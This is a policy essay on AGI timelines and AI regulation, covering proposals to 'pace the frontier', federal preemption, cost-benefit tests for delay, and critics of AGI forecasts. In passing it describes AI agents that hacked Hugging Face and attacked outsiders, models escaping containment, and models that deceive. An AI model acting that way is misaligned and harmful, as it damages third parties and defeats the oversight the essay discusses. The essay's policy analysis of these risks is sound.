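If AGI is two years away, developers have two years to learn how to build it safely, and governments have the same time to learn how to check that they have. People who see this as a reason for more oversight argue that developers will have less time to find and fix mistakes, some of which will be impossible to undo. They also argue that competing companies will be more tempted to cut corners as AGI gets closer, and that the public will not find out because outsiders can't see the work unless a law lets them.

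### Less time to learn from mistakes

Suppose researchers need six months to find and understand a flaw in a model. A company that builds a new generation of models every year can fix the flaw before the next one, but a company that builds one every two months may already have passed it on to three more.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because nobody could have used the extra time well. Models at the time could not act coherently on their own or deceive people much, so studying them would have revealed little about those dangers. Current models misbehave in ways researchers can learn from, and he now thinks an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk.

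A company can withdraw a faulty chatbot within hours, but it can't recall a stolen model or an engineered virus. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable version of the group of agents that hacked Hugging Face could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The argument that some harms are irreversible doesn't depend on AGI being near, since a disaster in 2040 would be just as permanent. But a short timeline takes away the chance to learn from small accidents before a large one.

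The pressure to cut corners depends on how near AGI is. A six-week delay takes about 6% of the remaining time if AGI is two years away, but only about 1% if it is ten years away. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter that now has more than 1,300 signatures. It described "intense competitive pressure" on each company and country not to slow down alone, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. OpenAI did pause training and testing of its most capable models in September. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says the pause came "at a real competitive cost" and that the company increasingly makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

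The public knows even less about AI companies than the companies know about each other. Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* Companies voluntarily publish some of their safety work, but Amodei has argued that their reasons for doing so could change as models become more powerful, so the law may have to require it (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill in Congress, would have the government track how far AI is building AI. Representative Pat Harrigan, who co-leads the bill, said in a statement from Rep. Whitesides's office that he wants people to understand this "before the technology outruns our ability to measure it".

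### A freeze that outlasts the forecasts

A ten-year freeze on state AI laws would run past the date by which Altman himself had forecast AGI, though nobody remarked on this at his Senate hearing in May 2025. Amodei made a similar point in the New York Times a month later, writing that AI could "change the world, fundamentally, within two years; in 10 years, all bets are off" (quoted in The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*). He called the freeze then before Congress "far too blunt an instrument" because it would stop states from acting and put no national policy in place.

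This argument is about consistency, so it holds whether or not the forecast is right. Someone who expects AGI by 2029 but wants no state regulation until 2035 is asking states not to act during the years that person considers most important. A person could support the same freeze without contradiction if they expected AGI in 30 years.

Most opponents of the freeze did not mention AGI. The Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium* quotes ten objections, and only Amodei's includes a prediction of when AI will transform the world. Others cite harms AI was already causing, such as deepfake pornography and fraud.

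The preemption in Obernolte and Trahan's draft bill would last three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, said at a panel on 1 December 2026 that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the preemption would last until January 2030. Altman's deadline of January 2029 and the dates that Amodei and Hassabis now give all fall within that period.

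But the three-year freeze, unlike the ten-year one, comes with federal duties. Under the June draft, large developers would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Breaking the rules could cost up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, from the same package, would also give developers 72 hours to report losing control of a model, even if nobody was hurt, according to the blog post *congress moves at tech pace the frontier act*. A repeat of the Hugging Face hack might not count as critical in New York but probably would under this bill.

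In Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, Dean Ball proposes a three-year "learning period" that pairs a ban on certain kinds of new state AI law with federal disclosure duties. He wants courts to deal with actual harm under existing law while politicians work out what they think about AI. Fiefia accepts that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but wants states to keep authority over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online.

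The mismatch is therefore a very good argument against a freeze alone, but a much weaker one against a freeze that comes with audits. It also applies to the audits, because the federal duties would expire along with the freeze unless Congress renewed them. If the bill passed in January 2027 and Hassabis's forecast proved right, the duties would lapse between three and fifteen months after AGI arrived.

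Amodei has become less willing to let federal law replace state law. In 2025 he accepted that a national transparency standard could override state ones. By November 2026 he wanted any federal bill to be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and he opposed any weakening of developers' liability for harm, as quoted by Mowshowitz in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

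The September essay proposed slowing the growth of AI's capabilities so that safety work could keep up, which Amodei calls "pacing". He set out three steps:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this at once, without waiting for others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress.
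3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators get a desk, a badge and a company laptop, and they can publish what they find, as CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí* explains. For the second step, Amodei suggests checkpoints. Once a model can escape ordinary containment, for example, it would have to pass a certification before its developer went further. An agreement between competitors to slow down looks like a cartel, so he wants the government to oversee it and grant an exemption from antitrust law. The third step has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*

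Amodei also wants the extra time for public debate about how society uses AI. Infobae's *Cuando la IA corre más rápido que el derecho* (2026) welcomes this, but points out that the debate gets little space in his essay, which is mostly about technology and geopolitics.

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law based on five principles. The table draws on summaries in Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* and Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026).

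| Principle | What the law would require |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Developers assess a new frontier model before training it or using it internally, as well as before release, and disclose serious incidents |
| Testing and auditing | Government agencies or licensed third parties test for biological, cyber, loss-of-control and other national security risks; the government can block release, training or internal use |
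| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier company gives outside evaluators employee-like access, on the model of bank supervision |
| Speed limit on self-improvement | A much more capable new model may not help build later ones for an initial 60 to 90 days |
| Pacing the frontier | An agency blocks training or deployment of models above a capability threshold until they meet matching safety and security standards |

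Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic's June proposal didn't cover models that a company uses only internally. The November outline covers them, but it still doesn't specify the capability thresholds, which Amodei wants a qualified agency to set.

The newest idea is a waiting period, which Amodei compares to the control rod in a nuclear reactor because it "limits the speed of the AI automation loop" (quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI 'speed limits', delays next frontier model*). With a 90-day wait, at most about four generations a year could each help build the next, however fast training became. A 60-day wait would allow about six. The rule would slow companies a great deal if they began to build each generation in a week, but hardly at all while they took half a year. The agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.

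Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic now voluntarily bars a new model that advances the frontier from doing research on future models for 14 days, which would still allow 26 generations a year. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI reports that Amodei describes these measures as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them. He also says that voluntary restraint is not enough, because a single company that ignored it could endanger the public.

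Mowshowitz likes the principles but doubts they would be effective. He thinks a company could easily write a risk report that satisfied the law and revealed little. He also says the laboratories, which have trade secrets to protect, have not given evaluators the full access they promised.

Others go much further and call for bans. In reply to the November essay, Representative Greg Casar wrote, "We must ban AI too powerful for humans to control" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026). In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), the campaigner Andrea Miotti also argued against waiting for "another warning shot".

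### What Altman, Musk and OpenAI offered

Altman replied to the first essay the day it came out. "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," he wrote, in a post that Reece (2026) quotes in *Pacing the frontier*, and he promised that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators. Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Outlook India pointed out that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. Altman committed OpenAI only to the first step, and Musk named no policy.

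On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that AI could help bring about fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and that these might outpace work on monitoring and safety. He therefore proposed that developers agree on limits that none of them would cross until they could better understand and monitor AI.

Pachocki would base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better predictions and, roughly, a more intelligent model. But he did not say exactly what would let developers exceed a limit, or who would verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). A model's skill at predicting text may also be a poor guide to whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

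Eight days later, Altman and Brockman added a more general principle, that there should be limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Even a perfectly obedient system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman called the principle "a high-level idea" and said the details would matter a lot (NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026)). OpenAI hasn't specified a numerical limit or who would enforce it, so for now the limits are a voluntary standard.

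### When is a delay worth its cost?

A simple test helps to judge any rule that slows developers down. The rule pays if

fall in the chance of disaster × loss from a disaster > cost of the delay

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a mandatory safety test delays new models by three months. While AGI is far off, the delay costs society $3 billion in lost benefits, and a disaster would cost $500 billion. The test is worth its cost if it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.6 percentage points (3 divided by 500).

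Now suppose AGI is near. AI does much more useful work, so the same delay costs $30 billion. It could also do more damage, so a disaster would cost $2 trillion. The safety test now has to lower the chance of disaster by more than 1.5 percentage points to be worth the delay.

| | AGI far off | AGI near | AGI near, better test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the chance of disaster | 1 point | 1 point | 2 points |
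| Loss from a disaster | $500 billion | $2 trillion | $2 trillion |
| Expected loss avoided | $5 billion | $20 billion | $40 billion |
| Cost of the delay | $3 billion | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Does the rule pay? | Yes | No | Yes |

In this example, the short timeline raised both the possible damage and the cost of delay, but it raised the cost of delay more, so a rule that was worthwhile when AGI was far off no longer is. The result reverses if a disaster close to AGI would cost $10 trillion, because the safety test would then have to lower the chance of disaster by only 0.3 percentage points to be worthwhile. Knowing when AGI will arrive therefore isn't enough to tell whether a rule is worthwhile. That also depends on whether the possible damage grows faster than the benefits as AGI approaches, and on how much the rule reduces the danger.

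How much a delay lowers the risk can also change with the date. If Amodei is right about the models of 2023, delaying them would have barely lowered the risk, so even an inexpensive delay would have failed the test. He is now asking for a lot of time. At $10 billion a month, a one-year slowdown would cost $120 billion and would have to cut the chance of a $2 trillion disaster by more than six percentage points, and a two-year slowdown would have to cut it by more than twelve.

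Rules that cause little delay, such as incident reports and embedded evaluators, are worth having on either timeline even if they reduce the risk only slightly. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, reach a similar conclusion for the Institute for Progress, a think tank. They are unsure whether the companies are right about self-improvement, so they want the government to take "low-regret" steps now that would let it slow AI later if it had to.

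The test is least useful when the loss is human extinction, because a large enough estimate of the loss can justify any delay. The New Indian Express points out that the people who want the delay often supply the estimate themselves. It compares this to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes every other consideration irrelevant. Delay could also do enormous harm, since Bostrom counts five million deaths a month that superintelligence might prevent. When the possible losses are huge on both sides, the answer depends almost entirely on how much a rule would reduce the risk, so its supporters should have to show that it would.

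### Would hurried rules be bad rules?

Legislators who believe that AGI is near may pass rules that nobody can carry out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed federal framework relies on things that do not yet exist, including methods for severe-risk evaluations, measures of self-improvement and certified assessors. It adds that carrying out a single sentence of the proposal can take several years' work.

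Rushing can make new rules less useful, as happened in American nuclear regulation. In 2019 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission until 2027 to write a simpler licensing route for advanced reactors. Four senators asked for faster action, and the commission moved the deadline to 2024. To meet it, the staff built on the rules for conventional reactors, and their draft ran to 1,200 pages, twice the length of either existing rule. *Regulatory rush job will be a disaster for advanced nuclear energy*, an opinion article in The Hill, reports that three-quarters of the developers who answered a survey said they would not use the new route.

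The commission's mistake was to write detailed requirements in a hurry by copying old ones. For AI, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested a middle course between detailed regulation and waiting, in which governments encourage companies to develop safety practices quickly and keep revising them. Critics would ask how often a company updates its practices and whether it resolves the questions it has left open. This approach suits disclosure and incident reports, but it is less help with the power to block a model, because the agency would need a reliable test before it could use that power fairly.

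### Who would control the controllers?

A government that can stop AI development in an emergency might also stop it for other reasons. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but says nothing about constraining officials. Le Pogam called the plan "Skynet with a press office", after the AI in the *Terminator* films, as quoted by Freedom Bunker. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic in March 2026, so political punishment of AI companies is a real possibility. A short timeline makes the danger worse because officials could prolong the emergency indefinitely by continuing to say that AGI is two years away.

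Some of the proposals spread power. Amodei would make the government follow a defined administrative process before blocking a model, let states pass stricter laws, and let courts award damages. The FRONTIER Act would have Congress's audit office report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the companies. These protections are useful, but a process that takes months may be too slow for an emergency, and an official who can skip the process can abuse that power. Senator Sanders's bill would concentrate authority further by creating a new cabinet-level agency for advanced AI, as MeriTalk reported.

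Il Foglio's *The vices and virtues of the AI giants* (2026) argues against giving governments control over the pace. It says that certified containment of test environments, limited permissions for AI agents, rapid incident reports and full liability would have dealt with the Hugging Face hack. This is persuasive for that hack, and all four remedies would still be oversight if the law required them. But containment gets harder as models become better at escaping, and liability has limits too. The New Indian Express notes that OpenAI's customers had little reason to punish the company because the agents attacked outsiders, and that nobody can insure against a catastrophe.

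### What if rivals do not slow down?

Hot Air objects to Amodei's law because it would bind only American developers. Hot Air adds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in November, scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also reports that the state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook".

China might slow down anyway, because its developers depend on American progress. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides behind the leader to save effort. They distill American models, copy methods that have already worked, and buy training data after the price has fallen. The leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power, which alone should give them a lead of about 13 months. The actual lead is only about half that, in large part because Chinese developers follow the Americans.

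If American companies held back each finished model for six months of testing, Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer to learn from it, so America's real lead might not shrink at all. Restrictions on research would reduce the lead more. ChinaTalk expects limits on computing power, or on using AI to automate AI research, to eliminate a good part of it but probably not all.

Amodei's waiting period limits the use of AI in research, so it is one of the rules that would slow progress more. It would still cause less delay than a halt of the same length, because researchers could keep using older models. If losing the newest model slowed research by a third, a 90-day wait would delay progress by 30 days, and a six-month lead would cover about six such waits. If the newest model did nearly all the research, each wait would delay progress by nearly the full 90 days, and two would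 use up the lead.

Extending the speed limit to China would require a way to check that China was complying. Amodei's model is SALT, the Cold War talks that limited nuclear missiles, which satellites could count. The New Indian Express replies that nobody can detect self-improvement from a distance, since a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions. Evaluators inside American companies could see the difference, but China is unlikely to let them into Chinese ones.

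## What if the claims are wrong or self-serving?

Lehane, Aschenbrenner and Amodei want different policies, but all of them treat AGI as something governments must prepare for soon. Others doubt that AGI is near, or distrust the people who say so. Many of them think that talk of AGI is already damaging policy, whether or not AGI ever arrives.

### What critics think the talk does to policy

The AI Now Institute argues that AGI is such an abstract and absolute goal that it takes priority over every other. The race to build it seems to have a momentum of its own, which gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the AI that already affects people. It also makes present harms look acceptable. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has dismissed the climate harm from data centres, arguing that people will not coordinate to solve climate change anyway, whereas AGI might solve it. The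 institute cites the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s as a warning. The US government spent a billion dollars on the programme, partly out of fear that Japan would dominate AI, and it failed to meet its own goals.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, explains why such promises last so long. Ordinary hype is about a product people can soon try, but "deep hype" promises to transform civilisation at an uncertain date, so nobody can check the promise in the meantime. Promoters can ask for quick investment and light regulation by describing AGI as imminent, then escape accountability by describing it as distant.

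This fits vague promises better than dated ones. Musk's forecast for 2025 has already failed, and Altman's runs out in January 2029. The theory is also hard to disprove. Belsunces Gonçalves treats both Altman's 2023 testimony about AI's dangers and Andreessen's hostility to regulation as ways for a technology elite to keep its power. If both support the theory, it is hard to think of anything a company could say that would count against it.

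AlgorithmWatch, a European group that investigates automated decision-making, is more concerned that the claims distract from present harms. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with the cigarette makers who met in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. AI executives instead talk about a much larger future harm, which makes discrimination and deepfakes look minor. Kayser-Bril thinks Musk had used this tactic before, when he promoted the hyperloop, a transport system that existed only in theory, to block plans for high-speed rail in California. The article's main political evidence is that the European Commission's president repeated the industry's warning about extinction in September 2023 and within months was pushing to weaken the AI Act.

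That sequence doesn't show that the warning caused the change, and the Act still became law with duties covering AI used in hiring and policing. Survey experiments also haven't found that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, also written for AlgorithmWatch, take long-term risks seriously. But they object that forecasts present AGI as a fixed condition to which every other policy has to adapt, rather than something a society could choose or prevent. People then, they say, ask how to make superintelligence safe instead of what kinds of AI they want. Müller and Spielkamp also think that warnings about superintelligence cost companies nothing, because profits are safe if the technology stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. That is true of the warnings themselves, but a compulsory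 test that delays a product by three months costs its developer a lot.

Sixteen researchers made a related case about science. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse:

- People use the same word and wrongly assume that they share a goal.
- Vague goals lead to experiments that nobody can refute.
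- Political choices look like technical ones.
- Money and luck decide which goals researchers pursue.
- Researchers put off hard decisions in the hope that a general system will make them unnecessary.
- The people whom the technology will affect have no say in its goals.

They want researchers to state specific goals, pursue many of them, and let more people help choose them. They also consider whether a better definition of AGI would be enough, perhaps one with levels like those for self-driving cars. They can't rule this out, but they expect people to keep attaching utopias and catastrophes to the word, however carefully somebody defines it.

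Salvaggio (2025), one of the sixteen, tells officials in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* to be doubly suspicious when companies propose policies built around AGI. The article follows an interview in which Ben Buchanan, formerly President Biden's AI adviser, and the journalist Ezra Klein tried to define AGI. They started with a system that does anything a person can do at a computer, only better, and ended with systems that can replace people in mentally demanding jobs. Salvaggio points out that the last definition would include calculators and automatic telephone switchboards. A law that imposed duties on a company once it built "AGI" would have the same problem, because a court could apply it to almost any software or to none.

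These critics disagree about what is wrong with current policy. AI Now and Kayser-Bril think talk of AGI leaves too few rules on harms people suffer today. Others fear that it will produce bad rules. Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance at Georgia Tech, makes both charges in the subtitle of *Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), which calls AGI an illusion that "distorts and distracts digital governance". A distracted government needs to pass more rules about present uses of AI, while one with distorted priorities may need to repeal some existing rules.

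### Do researchers think AGI is near?

Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. In its March 2025 report, 76% of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. As Salvaggio also reports, 77% would rather design systems with an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than pursue AGI directly. Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students (AAAI, 2025).

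Salvaggio's headline goes further than the evidence because the survey asked about a method, not a date. A researcher can believe bigger models alone will not reach AGI and still expect someone to find the missing idea next year. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews asked 103 AI researchers about both method and date, as reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. Just over 52% said AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, but 66% said AGI already existed or would within five years. Those figures total more than 100%, so at least 18% of the researchers must have held both views.

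The AAAI's figures are also old. Since early 2025, models have begun to prove open conjectures and to do much of the work of AI research. Developers achieved this partly by training models to reason at length and use tools, not only by making them bigger. The respondents may therefore have been right that scaling alone would not be enough, but it was wrong to infer from their answer that progress would be slow.

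Forecasts have mostly moved closer since then. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote that AI had improved at programming faster than they expected. Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario, brought forward his estimate of when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A larger survey by the research group AI Impacts, described in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), appeared in September 2026, though researchers had answered it in December 2024. The date by which respondents saw an even chance of machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2042 in this one. In this latest survey, the date for automating every occupation was 2098, and the researchers who ran it could not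 fully explain the 56-year gap.

| When people answered | Who answered | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published March 2025 | 475 respondents, mostly academics | 76% doubt that scaling current methods gives AGI | AAAI |
| December 2024 | 1,580 AI researchers | Even chance by 2042 that machines do every task better and more cheaply | Portfolio |
| April to May 2026 | Experts and practised forecasters on the LEAP panel | Median date for AGI: 2050 | Lee |
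| October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | 22% say AGI exists; another 44% expect it within five years | Playtech |

The panel's date of 2050 differs markedly from the others, but the panel used a strict definition of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that AGI had to beat the top tenth of human experts at 90% of non-physical work and cost no more than five times as much as a person. The experts may also have underrated progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, they gave AI an even chance of handling eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2030. By December 2026, models often finished tasks of that length, though perhaps not 80% of the time.

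Researchers disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, partly because they are answering different questions. Officials can't dismiss the companies' forecasts as views only companies hold, but they also have no consensus to rely on.

### Who gains from saying that AGI is near?

Companies that are trying to raise money benefit from claims that AGI is near. An investor who wants a return of 20% a year would pay about 58 cents today for a dollar due in three years, but only six or seven cents for a dollar due in 15 years. The same profits from AGI are therefore worth about nine times as much to that investor if they are expected in three years instead of 15. In April 2025, OpenAI raised up to $40 billion in what Belsunces Gonçalves calls the largest single funding round by a private technology start-up. One stated purpose was research on AGI.

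Companies might also gain if lawmakers focus on AGI. *AGI Hype*, a post on an online forum, considers four cases, depending on whether policy targets AGI or today's narrower systems and whether AGI arrives. It treats the effect on industry as unclear if AGI arrives. If it doesn't, companies lose from rules aimed at today's AI but gain from rules aimed at AGI, which don't apply to their actual products. A company that cared only about profit would therefore want governments to worry about AGI.

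The reasoning works only if rules about AGI don't affect today's products, but many do. Outside audits, incident reports and security standards apply to models that companies are selling now. A commenter on the post also objected that choosing a policy because Altman benefits from hype would be a serious mistake if AGI turned out to be near. A partial answer in the same thread is that rules against present harms may help with later ones, because many of the mechanisms are similar.

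People with much less to gain are worried too. AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at six leading venues, and it thinks those at the top AI companies were probably underrepresented. 51% of the respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in another survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. These researchers could be wrong, but stock options do not explain why so many of them are worried.

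### Who gains from asking for rules?

Regulatory capture means regulation shaped to serve the firms it is meant to restrain. An established company may welcome an expensive rule because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply.

Critics accused Amodei of wanting this when he called for slower development in September 2026. A Las Vegas Review-Journal editorial, reprinted in the Times Leader, described his call as "the old playbook of regulatory capture". It predicted that industry-approved controls would keep today's leaders on top almost permanently, and might protect them from lawsuits when their AI agents did damage. It compared the AI leaders to a Nevada power company defending its monopoly.

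In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) thinks Amodei is sincere but argues that each of his proposals happens to benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. One proposal would put outside evaluators inside AI companies, and Karpf doubts they would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Karpf argues that an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the pay, will sooner or later apply for one of those jobs. If investors in Anthropic make up the difference in pay, the evaluator depends on them instead. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before it collapsed. Supervisors inside banks can do their job, Karpf argues, because the government requires banks to admit them and can impose heavy fines.

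The editorial and Karpf draw opposite conclusions from the same suspicion. The editorial expresses doubt that officials understand AI well enough to regulate it. Karpf wants officials to do more, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who has said the agency could use its existing powers more aggressively.

A rule's details are better evidence of capture than who supports it. The heaviest duties in the California and New York laws that Anthropic supported fall on the largest developers, so they burden Anthropic and spare small rivals. The editorial's guess about lawsuits fits OpenAI's 2025 request for protection from liability much better than it fits the position of Amodei, who opposes weakening liability. In November Amodei also proposed that the law require evaluators, which addresses Karpf's main objection. That requirement would not settle who pays the evaluators,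 but a public body could charge every large developer a fee and hire them itself, so that no company could choose or dismiss them.

The companies can also reply that they have made sacrifices for their beliefs. OpenAI paused the training of its strongest models, and Anthropic delayed training its next one by at least six weeks. According to the editorial, Altman said that OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public because of safety concerns. Anthropic continued with its own plans to sell shares, and Karpf concludes that Amodei's worry comes second to commercial ambition. Yet Karpf considers Amodei more sincere than Altman, so the two men's conduct on share sales does not match their reputations.

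Making a sacrifice is better evidence of belief than publishing an essay, but a short delay is a smaller sacrifice for a company that is ahead than for its rivals. A six-week delay is also much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei thinks safety research needs. The delays make it unlikely that the warnings are pure marketing, but they don't show whether the companies would make much larger sacrifices.

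### The driverless-car precedent

About ten years ago, companies building driverless cars also said that their technology was a few years away and wanted Congress to override state rules on it.

| Company | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ford | August 2016: a mass-produced car without a steering wheel or pedals, for ride-hailing, by 2021 | No such car; the driverless-car company it backed, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
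| Lyft | September 2016: most Lyft rides in autonomous cars within five years | Almost none by 2021 |
| General Motors | November 2017: robotaxis in dense cities in 2019 | Paid driverless rides in San Francisco from 2022; GM stopped funding them in 2024 |
| Waymo | March 2018: up to 20,000 new cars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 36,000 paid trips a day by spring 2025 |

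In 2017 a lobbying coalition of Ford, Lyft, Uber, Volvo and Waymo backed the SELF DRIVE Act, as did the main carmakers' association, whose members included General Motors. Under the bill, states would have kept control of registration, insurance and traffic law but lost the power to regulate a driverless car's design, construction or performance. The companies mainly argued that a patchwork of state laws would hold the technology back, as OpenAI and Google later argued about AI.

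The bill would also have loosened federal rules. A manufacturer could sell 2,500 cars a year that did not meet every federal safety standard, and the bill would have raised that limit to 25,000 in the first year and eventually to 100,000. In return, companies would have had to send the federal regulator an assessment of their cars' safety, but the regulator could not have made them wait while it reviewed the assessment.

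The House passed the bill in September 2017 without a recorded vote. Several Senate Democrats held up a similar bill because of safety concerns. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. Neither bill had become law when that Congress ended, so the companies never got preemption, and they missed their target dates.

The main reason driverless car companies missed their forecasts was that the technology was harder to build than they had expected, not that state law held them back. Arizona put few restrictions on driverless cars, and Waymo, which launched its service there, still fell far short of its forecast. When Argo AI closed, Ford's chief executive said that profitable driverless cars at large scale were a long way off.

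States kept the power to suspend robotaxi permits, and it proved useful. In October 2023 a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits within weeks and said the company had withheld video of the dragging. If the SELF DRIVE Act had become law, Cruise could have argued in court that a state permit based on how safely a car drives was a rule about performance, and therefore void. Congress would have given up that protection in 2017 to speed up robotaxis that were supposed to arrive in 2019.

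But driverless cars did eventually work, despite the missed dates. Waymo now carries passengers in several cities and reports far fewer injuries per mile than human drivers cause. AI developers' forecasts have also been more accurate than the carmakers' were. Amodei's prediction about code came true about a year late, while Waymo had reached only about 4% of its forecast five years after its target date. The precedent is therefore weak evidence about whether the AI companies' dates are right, but it is still a reason not to give up existing powers in exchange for a predicted date.

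### What can an official do without trusting the forecast?

An official can begin with measures that existing AI already justifies. These measures would help more if AGI came soon.

| Measure | Use if AGI is decades away | Extra use if AGI is two years away |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of serious incidents | Show which products cause fraud, break-ins or injuries | Early warning that models are escaping control |
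| Independent tests of frontier models | Find hacking abilities that criminals could use now | Find dangerous abilities before a model helps to build the next one |
| Security standards for developers | Protect customers' data and trade secrets | Make it harder to steal a system that could do great damage |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes false safety claims | Tells the government about models that the public has never seen |
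| Technical staff in government | Help agencies buy and supervise AI competently | People who can advise in an emergency |
| Assessments of how AI affects people's rights | Catch discrimination in hiring, welfare and policing | Give the public a say before AI takes over more decisions |

The last measure comes from Müller and Spielkamp. The critics' demand for specific goals applies to all six measures. A rule can refer to models that find flaws in widely used software, or models that decide who gets a job interview, without mentioning AGI.

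Policies that are useful on any timeline may be too weak if the forecasts are right. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Clark listed some that he thought fit this description, including outside testing and better security at AI companies. He said they would almost certainly not be enough if powerful AI arrived in 2026 or 2027.

An official who wants to go further needs to estimate how likely the forecast is to be right, but a low probability is often enough. Suppose that a public testing programme costs $200 million a year and prevents $150 million of harm from today's models, plus another $2 billion a year if AGI is near. The present benefits fall $50 million short of the cost, so the programme is worthwhile if the chance that AGI is near is above 2.5% (50 divided by 2,000). An official who thought the companies were probably exaggerating should still pay for it. Now suppose that a long pause would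 cost $100 billion, do nothing about present harms, and prevent $400 billion of harm if AGI were near. The pause would be worthwhile only if that chance were above 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show why a drastic measure needs a more trustworthy forecast than a modest one does.

Officials can also check whether a company acts on its own claim, starting by asking for a definition, a date and a probability in writing. Lee notes that the *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, ended its latest predictions with "AGI 2027" and no definition, so nobody can grade that prediction fairly. LEAP's panel defined AGI by performance and cost, which are measurable.

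Officials can compare what the company tells them with what it tells investors. A company that sells shares to the public can face penalties for misleading investors, so a forecast that appears in its speeches but not in its filings deserves less weight. Officials can also check whether the company's requests fit the date it predicts for AGI. A ten-year freeze on state law, for example, did not fit the date Altman predicted.

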